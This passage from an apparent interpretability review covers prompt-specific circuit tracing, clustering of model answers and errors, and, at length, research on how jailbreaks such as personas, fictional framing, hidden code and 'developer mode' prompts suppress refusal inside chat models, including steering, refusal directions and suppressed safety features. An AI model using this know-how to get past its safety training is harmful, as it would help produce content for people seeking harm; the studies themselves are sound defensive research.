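The edges in DCD-Cluster show which components communicated, but not what information they passed on. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt and includes some of that information. Its method, ACC++, looks for what caused each attention head to attend to a particular token.

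A head computes a score for how much token d should draw on token s. The score is xᵈᵀΩxˢ, where xᵈ and xˢ are the activations at the two tokens and Ω is a matrix of the head's weights. Singular value decomposition rewrites this score as a sum over pairs of directions:

xᵈᵀΩxˢ = Σₖ σₖ (xᵈ · uₖ)(vₖ · xˢ).

Here uₖ is a direction the head reads at token d, vₖ is the matching direction at token s, and σₖ is the strength of the match. Suppose there are two pairs, with strengths of 2 and 1. If xᵈ has the values 3 and 1 along its two directions and xˢ has the values 1 and 2, the score is 2 × 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 × 2 = 8. These activations are sums of earlier components' outputs. If an earlier head supplied 2 of the 3 in xᵈ's first direction, it contributed 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 of the 8 points. Franco and colleagues call one component's contribution along one direction a signal.

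ACC++ ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the head's attention and removes them, largest first, until the attention drops below a threshold, which for IOI is 2.5 times the average attention per token. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and the method repeats the process for the heads that sent them. It needs only one run of the model and no altered prompt, which helps with real failures, where a suitable altered prompt may be hard to write. The circuits are also small, with an average of 85 nodes and 154 edges for IOI on GPT-2.

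Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. In ABBA prompts, the recipient comes first ("Ann and Tom", then "Tom gave"), and in BABA prompts, the giver comes first. They traced a circuit for each prompt the model answered correctly and treated it as a set of edges, each paired with the direction it used. The distance between two circuits is 1 minus their Jaccard similarity. If two circuits have 150 pairs each and share 100, their similarity is 100/200 and their distance is 0.5. They then grouped the circuits with hierarchical clustering, measuring the distance between two clusters as the average distance between their members.

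GPT-2's circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each name order, with no clear subdivision by wording. Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, had many smaller clusters that matched the wording instead. Gemma-2 2B's circuits didn't cluster cleanly by either. The same prompts can fall into different groups on different models, so an investigator can't apply one model's grouping to another.

The clusters also became more distinct as the circuits became more detailed, from listing only components to including edges and directions. In GPT-2, for example, both clusters use head (9,9), the tenth head in the tenth layer (numbering starts at 0), which copies the recipient's name to the output. But the signals that direct its attention differ so much between the two clusters that their cosine similarity is negative.

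In a BABA prompt, the recipient is the second name. Four earlier heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head (9,9) attends to that signal. In an ABBA prompt, the recipient is the first name, so this mechanism can't work, and head (9,9) receives more general signals about parallel structure instead. A signature that listed only heads would include (9,9) in both cases and might merge the two mechanisms.

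The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the clusters. For 63% of GPT-2's signals, a second language model could use the description to distinguish texts that strongly activated the signal from random ones. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions only suggestive. They also found that intervening on the signals changed performance on IOI more than intervening on random signals did. A more direct test of the two clusters would be to swap the signals between ABBA and BABA prompts and check whether head (9,9) then copied the wrong name.

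If a circuit found on one group of prompts also works on another, that doesn't prove the two groups share a mechanism. Rai and colleagues' GPT-2 circuit for BABA prompts scored 0.55 on ABBA prompts, close to the ABBA circuit's 0.59. The ABBA circuit scored only 0.52 on BABA prompts, where the BABA circuit scored 0.85. By this measure, the BABA circuit nearly covers both name orders. This is compatible with the previous finding, because an edge in Rai's circuits carries everything the first component sends to the second, so one set of edges can carry both kinds of signal.

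Both methods put each prompt in exactly one group, which may not suit tasks where the model combines several mechanisms. *ADAG* (2026) traces circuits in Llama 3.1 8B for 10,000 addition problems and sorts the circuits' components, rather than the prompts, into 256 clusters. In the circuit for 18 + 24, one cluster is active mainly when the sum is near 40 or 140, and another when the sum is even. This fits an earlier finding by Nikankin and colleagues that language models add by combining many such rules of thumb.

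The problem 18 + 24 would share one of these rules with 19 + 22, because both sums are near 40, and the other with 50 + 52, because both sums are even. Any clustering of the prompts has to separate 18 + 24 from one of these two problems. If a wrong sum came from one faulty rule among several good ones, grouping the components would probably locate the fault better than grouping the prompts.

### Many answers to one question

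Researchers have also grouped texts by the features that affect a model's output. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2025) clusters samples from a dataset by the similarity of their causal features, to find circuits that recur across many contexts. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) describes that work as a precursor, but keeps the prompt fixed and clusters a model's different answers to it.

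The experiment used 300 ambiguous questions and 500 different answers to each, sampled from Qwen3-8B with at most 20 tokens per answer. Each answer gets two signatures. One is an embedding of its meaning, and the other lists how much each feature active in the question contributed, on average, to the answer's tokens. The features come from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input.

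The method looks for clusters that minimize

L = H + βₑDₑ + βₐDₐ,

where Dₑ and Dₐ measure how far the answers lie from their cluster's center in meaning and in attribution, and the two β values set the weight of each. H is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which penalizes having many clusters. Splitting a single cluster into two equal halves raises H by ln 2, or 0.69, so the split is worthwhile only if it reduces the weighted distances by more than that. Splitting a cluster that holds 20% of the total probability in half costs only 0.14. The investigator doesn't choose the number of clusters directly, but the weights largely determine it. For one question, doubling them increased the number from three to nine.

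That question was who sang a song called "If god was one of us", and it is a useful example because the model failed, wrongly naming many different artists, including Gloria Gaynor, Dusty Springfield and The Highwaymen. Of the three clusters, one contained solo singers with the song title in bold, another contained solo singers with the title in plain type, and the third contained bands with extra details about them. The names varied widely within each cluster, so the method had grouped the answers by style, which doesn't help explain why the model got the artist wrong. This is likely partly because the attributions average over the whole answer, although only a few tokens name the artist. Attributing just those tokens might produce more useful groups.

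Cho and colleagues tested their clusters by steering. They took a typical answer from each cluster, found the 5 or 10 features with the largest attributions, and strengthened or weakened them by varying amounts. They measured whether the cluster's answers became more or less likely. The correlation between steering strength and effect was 0.21 to 0.39, depending on the settings, compared with −0.13 to 0.05 for clusters based only on meaning and 0.12 to 0.23 for a randomly chosen answer from the original clusters.

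This is fair evidence that the answers in a cluster depend on some of the same features, but weaker evidence that different clusters have different causes. An attribution already estimates what happens when someone changes a feature, so clusters built from attributions have an advantage in this test. The measure also compares the tokens of a cluster's answers with the model's whole vocabulary, not with the answers in other clusters, so features that made every answer more likely would still score well.

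### From correct answers to failures

Most of the evidence for these methods concerns correct answers. Rai and colleagues chose tasks that each model performs reasonably well and measured its preference for the right answer, and Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the model got right. A circuit for correct answers may leave out whatever causes the errors. The models studied are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

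Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared the answers of four IOI circuits for GPT-2 with the full model's. Researchers had worked out one circuit by hand, and the other three came from automatic methods. The circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The test allowed only the two names in the prompt as answers, so a circuit that didn't reproduce the model's error gave the correct name.

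The circuit worked out by hand had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors. This can happen because faithfulness is calculated from margins averaged over all the prompts. Suppose a model has a margin of 3 on 99 prompts and −1 on the one it gets wrong, for an average of 2.96. If the ablated model's margin is 0, a circuit with a margin of 3 on all 100 prompts would have a faithfulness of 3/2.96, or about 1.01. That is close to the perfect score of 1, but the circuit doesn't reproduce the model's only error.

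The rarity of errors in IOI doesn't fully explain why circuits reproduce them poorly. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, 38.4% of the examples that Zhang and colleagues used to find a circuit in Gemma-2 2B were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Giving errors half the total weight in a search for IOI circuits raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

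The model also makes some errors by a small margin, so even a small difference between the circuit and the model can reverse them. When Zhang and colleagues compared correct and wrong answers with similar margins, several of the gaps on science questions shrank, but the gaps on IOI remained. On a task of completing a Python function's documentation, however, one circuit reproduced a larger share of the errors (69.4%) than of the correct answers (65.6%).

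Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts of the IOI circuit. They restored attention heads that the original, hand-derived circuit had left out, each at particular positions in the prompt, and kept 63 of these additions. On 26,000 new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 169 of the model's 225 errors (75.1%), up from 32 (14.2%), while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding the same number of heads at random helped less. Much of what causes these errors therefore lies outside the original circuit, and clustering failures by the edges inside it would miss those causes.

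Individual errors also had different causes. In one, the restored heads changed the signal later heads used to select a name, and the model answered "Courtney" instead of "Sara". In another, they changed how the names were represented in the input to later heads, and the model answered "Vanessa" instead of "Katie". From the outputs alone, both errors look like choosing the wrong one of two names. These traces confirm that one surface failure can have several mechanisms, though they don't show how many errors each accounts for.

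To group failures by their circuits, an investigator has to take prompts where the model fails and trace its preference for the wrong answer over the right one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, do this for failures on ordinary benchmarks. They look for the earliest token at which an answer goes wrong and an alternative to replace it. They accept the pair only if the model clearly preferred the wrong token and substituting the alternative leads to a correct answer. They then use a form of layer-wise relevance propagation to trace that preference back through the model.

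Tan and colleagues found usable pairs for only a minority of failures: 40.7% in math, 20.8% in following instructions, 19.6% in coding and 17.0% in long tasks with software tools. The rest would be excluded before clustering, and the failures that remain are probably those with a single, clear mistake. Tan and colleagues conclude that this kind of attribution is informative for some failures but can't be applied to all.

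In the date example, the pair of tokens is easy to find because the model answers "32" when the right answer is "31". A misread date and a bad subtraction both give this pair, so only the edge scores could separate them. The investigator could then find a circuit for each cluster and check whether it reproduces the exact wrong answers in its own cluster but not in the other, using random groups as a control.

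Even an exact match needs checking against simpler explanations. In one attempt to improve the IOI circuits, Zhang and colleagues replaced the ablated activations with values from prompts the model got wrong. The circuits then reproduced more errors, but just shifting the output toward the repeated name reproduced at least as many.

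## Whether different jailbreaks work in different ways inside the model

A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that makes a language model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks give the model a persona without rules. Others present the request as fiction, dictate the style of the reply, hide the request in code, or add a string of apparent nonsense found by a search program. The visible failure is the model's compliance, whichever jailbreak caused it.

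The attacks look different enough to suggest different causes. An earlier paper by Wei and colleagues proposed two. A prompt may make the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its safety training, or it may put the request in a form that the safety training didn't cover. If all jailbreaks instead share one mechanism, a single repair might also stop attacks not yet invented. Jailbreaks are also convenient to study because each one can be compared with the same request without the jailbreak.

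### Clusters that match the type of attack

The founding study is *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024). The researchers combined 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests and tested them on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For the main analysis, they kept the 12 to 14 types that worked well on each model.

Their signature is a difference between two activations in a middle layer, both at the last token of the instruction:

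Δa = a(with jailbreak) − a(without jailbreak).

If the activation is (5, 2) with the jailbreak and (4, −1) without it, the signature is the difference, (1, 3). Subtracting the plain request's activation removes much of the effect of its topic, so a question about fraud and one about weapons can have similar signatures if they use the same jailbreak.

When Ball and colleagues plotted the signatures along their first two principal components, prompts with the same type of jailbreak grouped together. On the two Vicuna models, related types were also close together, with personas near other personas and fiction near other indirect writing tasks. This pattern was weaker on the other two models.

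These groups are weak evidence of how the jailbreaks work. Most types use a fixed template, so all the prompts of one type contain nearly the same added text, and the signature will reflect that text whether or not it affects refusal. The nonsense strings differ from prompt to prompt and still form a group, but that could be because they are all nonsense. Ball and colleagues point out that the groups resemble a sorting by meaning, and that jailbreaks with different meanings could still trigger the same process.

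### One correction for many types

To test this, they averaged the signatures of each jailbreak type into a jailbreak vector. They took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type that they hadn't used to build the vectors, and subtracted one type's vector from the activations at every token while the model answered. They also added the vectors to the activations for plain harmful requests to see whether this would cause a jailbreak. As controls, they used a random vector of the same length.

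| Model | Jailbreaks still successful after subtracting a jailbreak vector | After subtracting a random vector | Plain requests answered after adding a jailbreak vector | After adding a random vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 13B | 0% to 13% | 66% | 34% to 83% | 3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0% to 14% | 57% | 43% to 89% | 19% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% to 0.4% | 61% | 27% to 93% | 0% |
| MPT 7B | 0% to 11% | 71% | 41% to 69% | 19% |

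The ranges cover the results for the different types' vectors, with each vector's result averaged over all the jailbreak types it was tested against. Only about one test in 13 used a vector on its own type, so these figures mostly measure how well the vectors work on other types. The vector for the nonsense strings stopped every jailbreak in the test sets of the three models it was built for. The random vector sometimes reduced success only by garbling the answer, while most jailbreak vectors led to a direct refusal, so the difference between them is probably larger than the table shows.

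The vectors of different types mostly had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, so they were only partly similar. An invented example shows how partial similarity could be enough for transfer. Suppose the first number in an activation measures refusal and the other two reflect the prompt's style. A plain harmful request gives (3, 0, 0), and the model refuses. A persona changes the activation by (−3, 3, 0), and a fictional setting changes it by (−3, 0, 3). The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 9/18, or 0.5.

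With the fictional setting, the activation is (0, 0, 3), and the model complies. Subtracting the persona vector gives (3, −3, 3). The style numbers are now wrong, but the refusal value is back at 3, so the model refuses. It would refuse whether the persona and the fictional setting had lowered the refusal value through the same mechanism or different ones.

The vectors should share a component because each one compares prompts that the model mostly answers with prompts that it mostly refuses, and so should contain the difference between answering and refusing. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that removing a single direction from a model's activations is enough to stop it refusing. Ball and colleagues consider their results consistent with that finding.

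Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks work by making the request look less harmful to the model. They found a harmfulness direction by comparing the model's activations on harmful questions with those on similarly worded harmless ones. Most of the successful jailbreaks reduced the activations' similarity to this direction, but the size of the reduction didn't match how often a jailbreak worked. On Qwen, one persona jailbreak worked on 97% of requests with a comparatively small reduction. Fictional settings and distracting extra tasks caused the largest reductions but weren't the most successful types. The researchers conclude that making requests look less harmful may not be the only way to jailbreak a model.

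### One mechanism or one shared late step

The steering results could mean that different jailbreaks act through the same mechanism, or that they have different causes that all affect the same later step, where a single correction fixes them all. In the date example, changing 32 to 31 at the end would correct the answer whether the error came from a misread date or a bad subtraction.

He, Xu and colleagues (2024) support the first reading in *JailbreakLens*. Across seven attack methods and five models, they found that jailbreaks strengthen components that promote words of agreement and weaken components that promote words of refusal. But they chose those components by their effect on such words, and any successful jailbreak has to change the balance between agreeing and refusing somewhere in the model, so either reading would predict a consistent pattern in those components. The same applies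 to *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026), which measures a characteristic shift in three models that accept images as well as text. The shift is larger for jailbreaks than for refused prompts in the middle and deep layers, where the effects of separate causes might already have converged.

Corrections at different depths could distinguish the two readings. Ball and colleagues steered with vectors from one middle layer, so their results can't show whether the types had already converged there. An investigator could extend the test as follows:

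1. Choose two types of jailbreak, A and B, and compute a vector for each at every layer.
2. Subtract A's vector from successful B prompts at one layer at a time, and record how often the model refuses.
3. Do the same with B's own vector and with a random one.
4. Repeat the test with A and B exchanged.

Suppose that at layer 5, B's own vector restores refusal on 80% of the prompts and A's vector on 10%, while at layer 20 both restore it on 90%. That would suggest separate causes that converge between those layers. If A's vector worked as well as B's own at every layer, a shared mechanism would be more likely. B's own vector is an essential control because steering in early layers may not work for any jailbreak. Researchers could also remove the refusal direction from A's vector and test it on B again. If it no longer worked, the transfer probably came from adding the refusal direction back.

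Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, have run a similar comparison of layers, though on an artificial jailbreak. They induced a compliant persona in Llama-3.1-8B by adding a direction to its activations at layer 20. On 313 harmful requests, refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. (Only 42.2% of the responses were clear compliance, while 56.2% were incoherent or leaked only part of the harmful information.) They then tried to bring the refusals back:

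| Correction | Refusals |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.6% |
| Add the refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% |
| Add the refusal direction at layer 22 | 42.8% |
| Add the refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% |
| Remove the persona direction at layer 18 | 1.9% |
| Remove the persona direction at layer 20 | 96.8% |
| Remove the persona direction at layer 22 | 85.9% |
| Remove the persona direction at layer 24 | 49.8% |
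| Remove a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal but that the persona keeps it from being expressed in late layers. The design of the experiment partly guarantees that answer. They add the persona at layer 20, so removing it there just undoes the addition, and removing it at layer 18 can't work because it isn't present yet. The result for layer 22 is more informative because the model had by then computed two more layers with the persona present. Removing the persona at that layer still restored most refusals, while removing a random direction didn't.

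The persona and refusal directions were also close to perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.18, so the persona didn't simply cancel the refusal signal. Here, adding refusal back late in the model corrects much of a problem with a different cause. A real jailbreak enters through the prompt, at the first layer, so comparing depths in the same way could show where its effects join those of other jailbreaks.

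### Evidence for different causes

A model could comply with a harmful request because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it does but still fails to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that these two cases differ in the model's internal activity. They examined this activity at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some fixed formatting tokens. Harmful requests that the model accepted lay near other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but near other accepted requests at the end of the prompt.

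Zhao and colleagues found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal, each measured at its own token, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. To test whether the directions also have different effects, they asked the model if a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answers "No" for a harmless request. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

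This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model classifies the request. The refusal direction's role is less clear, because "No" is itself a word of refusal. When a commenter raised this problem on their post about the work, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may act mainly by producing words of refusal, without a deeper decision not to answer. If so, it is close to the output, and many different jailbreaks could plausibly affect it. The post also reports that harmfulness directions vary more across categories of harm than refusal directions do, which also fits the idea that different causes lead to a common step.

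For some types of jailbreak, Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal fell while the harmfulness signal stayed high. This makes it harder to interpret the drop in harmfulness that Ball and colleagues measured, which may have been partly a drop in refusal. They took their main measurement at the tag that closes the instruction, where Arditi and colleagues found signs of the decision to refuse. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all the tokens instead, the drop was smaller on three of the four models.

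Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both directions for three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. In a late layer, while the model was still reading the prompt, the attacks differed clearly:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | stays active | falls |
| Rewording of the request | falls | stays active |
| Request hidden in code | falls | falls |

Once the model was writing its reply, the persona and rewording attacks both lay close to ordinary harmful replies, with strong signals in both directions. The code attack stayed apart, with weaker signals. So the first two attacks start differently and end up looking similar, which supports the idea that separate causes converge. But each family has only one attack, and Chua and colleagues measured the replies at the token where each attack's signals peaked, which may make the attacks look more alike.

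The rewording attack succeeded even though the refusal signal was active at the end of the prompt. This also counts against the simplest version of the shared late step, because a missing refusal signal at that point can't be what all successful jailbreaks have in common. If they all share a step, it would have to come later, but some may not share one.

Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned the model so that harmful requests activate both directions, in the prompt and in the reply. An attack that suppresses one signal should still trigger a refusal through the other. The average success rate of four attacks fell by a factor of 4.7 on Llama and 4.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. This was one repair for attacks that had suppressed different signals, so a repair that works on every cluster doesn't show that the clusters share a cause.

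### Probes that fail on new attacks

If jailbreaks share a mechanism, a classifier trained to detect it in some attacks should also detect it in others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 35 attack methods, 300 harmful requests and five models. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from a model's activations at the last token of the prompt.

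When the training examples covered all the attacks, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two, where guessing would give 50%. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. They conclude that different attacks exploit distinct features of the prompt. The probes did consistently better on unfamiliar attacks in only one model, a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning.

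A probe can also fail on a new attack simply because it learned to recognize types of attack, not what makes them succeed. Suppose persona prompts succeed 80 times out of 100 and fictional ones 20 times out of 100. A probe that only recognizes the type of attack could predict success for every persona prompt and failure for every fictional one. It would be right 80% of the time without detecting anything about why either attack works, and it would have no basis for predicting the success of a third type. Success rates did differ widely between attacks in this study. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the median attack worked 4% of the time and the best one 40%.

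So the probes' failure to transfer is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it first appears, and it doesn't contradict Ball's results. Steering transfers if one type's vector contains the component that matters for another type, whatever else it contains. To transfer, a probe has to separate that component from everything else that predicts jailbreak success in its training data, which is harder.

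Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to steer the models. Probes with a hidden layer changed compliance more, and more reliably, than linear ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the relevant features don't lie along straight directions. If they are right, signatures based on PCA or average differences could miss real groups. However, they steered with linear probes by adding the same vector at every token, whereas with hidden-layer probes they adjusted each activation in several small steps until the probe's output changed. That extra flexibility may explain some of the advantage.

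The answer may also depend on the model. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) looks only at outputs and sorts the high-risk openings of replies by how they relate to the openings that were likely without the attack. Across the same nine attacks, 75.6% of the high-risk openings on Gemma 4 were new, meaning they fell outside the range measured for the plain request. On Qwen 3.8, 56.7% had been within that range but became high-risk only in the context of the attack. The study describes these categories as observable patterns, not a breakdown of causes, but the results suggest that groupings of jailbreaks, like those of circuits, may differ between models.

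### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, ask why one particular jailbreak worked, whereas the studies described so far look for patterns that hold across many prompts. Their method, LOCA, starts with a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. It then looks for a short list of internal changes that would make the model refuse the jailbroken version too.

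LOCA patches activations from the plain prompt into the jailbroken one, but only along the directions of sparse autoencoder features. It works on one layer at a time:

1. Match the tokens of the two prompts. The formatting tokens at the end are the same in both. To match the rest, LOCA repeats or skips tokens of the plain request until it is as long as the jailbroken one.
2. For every token and every feature, estimate how much closer the model's prediction of its first word would come to the prediction for the plain request if the feature took its value from there.
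3. Make the single change with the best estimate and run the model again.
4. Recompute all the estimates and repeat, up to 20 times in the experiments.

The distance between the two predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. LOCA estimates the effect of a change by multiplying the gradient of this distance along the feature's direction by the size of the change. Suppose the distance rises by 0.5 for each unit of a feature, and the feature's value is 4 on the jailbroken prompt and 1 on the plain one. Patching the feature lowers its value by 3, so the distance should fall by about 1.5. The estimates need updating after each step because one patch can change the effect of the next. A version of LOCA that computed them only once did worse.

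On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA needed an average of about six to eight changes in the early layers to produce a refusal, and from layer 7 it succeeded on every prompt tested. On Gemma 3 27B, it needed about nine, and only from layer 36 on. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes. In Llama's early layers, most of the changes were on tokens of the user's prompt, but by the middle layers, more were on the formatting tokens at the end, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal.

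One jailbreak told the model that it was running in a special mode for developers. Two changes in layer 11 were enough to make the model refuse. One strengthened a feature active on harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature active on harmless requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak suppressed a response to harm and made the request look like ordinary programming. In layer 3, a refusal took five changes, the last of which strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions. That seems an unlikely cause of a refusal, so they suspect that they misinterpreted the feature. The changes show that these features affect refusal, but not that the descriptions of them are right.

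"Refusal" also has a narrow meaning in most of these results. In LOCA, a success means that the model's most likely first word matches its first word on the plain request. But a model can begin as if refusing and then comply, and Kumar and Ahuja found cases where the first word was misleading.

Kumar and Ahuja don't group their explanations, but an investigator could. Each explanation is a set, like a circuit traced for a single prompt, and lists features with the direction of each change. Token positions can't be compared between prompts of different lengths, but the investigator could label each position as part of the request, the jailbreak's added text or the formatting. They could then base the distance between two explanations on their Jaccard similarity.

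Such a grouping could be wrong for several reasons. LOCA finds one set of changes that works, but there may be others. If two features are nearly interchangeable, it might use one for the first prompt and the other for the second, which would wrongly separate the prompts. The grouping might also reflect the category of harm, since features for weapons and fraud will probably differ even if the jailbreak works the same way on both. In the middle layers, the explanations may all involve the same few refusal features, which would group together jailbreaks with different causes. The early layers should be better for finding those causes, although Kumar and Ahuja found the features there harder to interpret.

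An investigator could also test the clusters easily by taking the list of features from one jailbreak, setting those features in a second jailbreak to their values from the plain version of the second request, and checking whether the model refuses. If the lists usually restore refusal within a cluster but not outside it, and random lists of the same length don't restore it anywhere, the clusters probably reflect real differences in mechanism. Testing each type of jailbreak with several categories of harm would show whether the clusters follow the type of jailbreak or the category of harm.

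### Gradual shifts and suppressed features

Researchers who take a signature from a single layer assume that it is a suitable layer to examine. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) plotted activations from layers 5, 10 and 15 of Llama-2-7B, with 150 prompts in each category. At layer 5, jailbreaks lay between harmless and harmful requests, and by layer 15 they lay among the harmful ones. Wagle and colleagues describe this as a gradual shift rather than a sudden switch to a different mode.

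*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) follows prompts into deeper layers. In its example, a jailbreak is closest to refused requests around layers 16 to 20, and after about layer 22 it moves toward requests the model answers. Some prompts move back and forth. This is compatible with Wagle's finding because Wagle's plots stop at layer 15.

Jailbreaks can still form separate groups when the movement through the layers is gradual. Wagle and colleagues report pronounced clusters at layer 15, and their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of one older model. But because of the movement, the groups can depend on the layer. Suppose three jailbreaks have distances of (2, 8, 3), (2, 3, 3) and (2, 8, 8) from the harmless prompts at an early, a middle and a late layer. All three match at the early layer, the first matches the third at the middle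 layer, and the first matches the second at the late layer. Using all three distances as the signature would keep them apart.

Wagle and colleagues also tried an intervention on the only 4 of their 30 attacks that had worked. In each case, they switched off the three features that the attack had activated most, but the model still didn't refuse. They suggest that the attacks spread their effects over many features. Another possibility is that the important change was a feature that the attack had turned off, in which case switching off active features wouldn't help.

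On any prompt, about 99% of the features that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can detect are inactive. Most are inactive because the prompt contains nothing relevant to them, but a feature can also be inactive because other features suppress it. If a request contributes 5 to a safety feature's input and a fictional setting contributes −4, the total is 1. If the feature needs at least 2 to become active, its recorded value is 0. An unrelated feature, such as one for cooking, would also have a value of 0, so a signature made of active features can't distinguish the two. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked for suppressed features in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

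Swain and Dutta picked 50 features per model that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones. For 78% to 100% of these features, depending on the model, switching off that feature alone made the model comply with a statistically significant share of requests it had refused. Switching off the most important feature reversed 82.5% of the refusals it was tested on. When an automated attack reworded refused requests until they succeeded, suppression of the highest-ranked features rose two- to fourfold, and their activation fell by up to 80%.

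The rewording also changed the prompt, so the lower activation could have had other causes. Swain and Dutta therefore kept the prompt the same and strengthened only the features that suppress the safety features. The safety features became less active and the model complied more often, while strengthening random features did not have this effect. This is good evidence that suppression can cause a jailbreak. It doesn't show how many jailbreaks depend on suppression, because the only real attacks tested were reworded prompts.

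Their ranking can score a feature highly even when other features suppress it unusually weakly. The score is the product of three numbers: how well the model's activations match the feature's input pattern, how strongly other features suppress it, and how often switching it off leads to compliance. They express the first two relative to the average feature, so both can be negative. A feature with −2, −2 and 0.5 therefore scores 2, the same as one with 2, 2 and 0.5.

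Comparing a jailbreak with the plain, refused request shows which features the jailbreak suppressed. If a safety feature has a value of 5 on the plain request and 0 on the jailbreak, the difference is −5, while the feature for cooking has a difference of 0. Ball's signature contains such decreases in aggregate, and LOCA can restore a feature that the jailbreak has suppressed. The comparison has to be with a refused request because safety features would hardly be active on a harmless one. Wagle and colleagues found no link between suppression and success, but they compared their attacks with harmless prompts.

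Even the difference can be the same for two separate causes. Hiding a request in code might reduce its contribution to the safety feature from 5 to 1, with no suppression. A fictional setting might leave that contribution at 5 but add a suppressing contribution of −4. The feature falls from 5 to 0 in both cases, so both jailbreaks have the same signature, and adding the feature back would correct both. Distinguishing them would require a signature that lists the positive and negative contributions to the feature's input separately, which here are (1, 0) and (5, −4).

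## Sorting factual and reasoning errors by where the computation broke

Researchers know roughly how language models answer simple factual questions, so they can try to sort wrong answers by the stage that failed. Suppose a model is completing "The capital city of France is". While it processes the word "France", its MLP blocks retrieve facts about the country. Attention heads in later layers then select the fact needed and bring it to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, proposed that a failure at either stage can cause hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

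### Failed retrieval and failed selection

Yu and colleagues tested Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J, three older models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, on fill-in-the-blank queries from a set of about 80,000. They used the logit lens to see which facts a layer had retrieved. A model's final step turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer's output to show what the model would predict at that point.

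Suppose an MLP block's output is (2, 1), and the final step represents "Paris" as (1, 1), "Lyon" as (2, 0) and "Rome" as (0, 1). If we ignore some rescaling, each city's score is the dot product of its vector and the block's output, which gives 3 for Paris, 4 for Lyon and 1 for Rome. "Paris" therefore ranks second in this layer.

For each wrong answer, Yu and colleagues ranked the right answer this way in every layer, using the MLP output at the last token of the subject ("France"). If the right answer reached the top 1% of the vocabulary in any layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved it but failed to select it. Otherwise, they concluded that retrieval had failed. They call the first type answer extraction hallucinations and the second knowledge enrichment hallucinations.

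| Model | Queries answered correctly | Errors from failed retrieval | Errors from failed selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The difference between Pythia and GPT-J is surprising, since they are similar in size and accuracy. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has less general knowledge than Pythia, but they acknowledge that the logit lens only approximates what a layer encodes, particularly in early layers. If GPT-J stores facts in a form the lens can't read, the rule would count them as never retrieved.

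The rule can also let answers pass by chance, because it takes the best rank from many layers. If the right answer's rank were random and independent in each of Llama-2's 32 layers, it would reach the top 1% in at least one layer 27.5% of the time. Real ranks are neither random nor independent, so the true rate of lucky passes could be higher or lower. Checking how often the wrong capitals pass the same test would be a useful control.

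### How well the evidence supports two types

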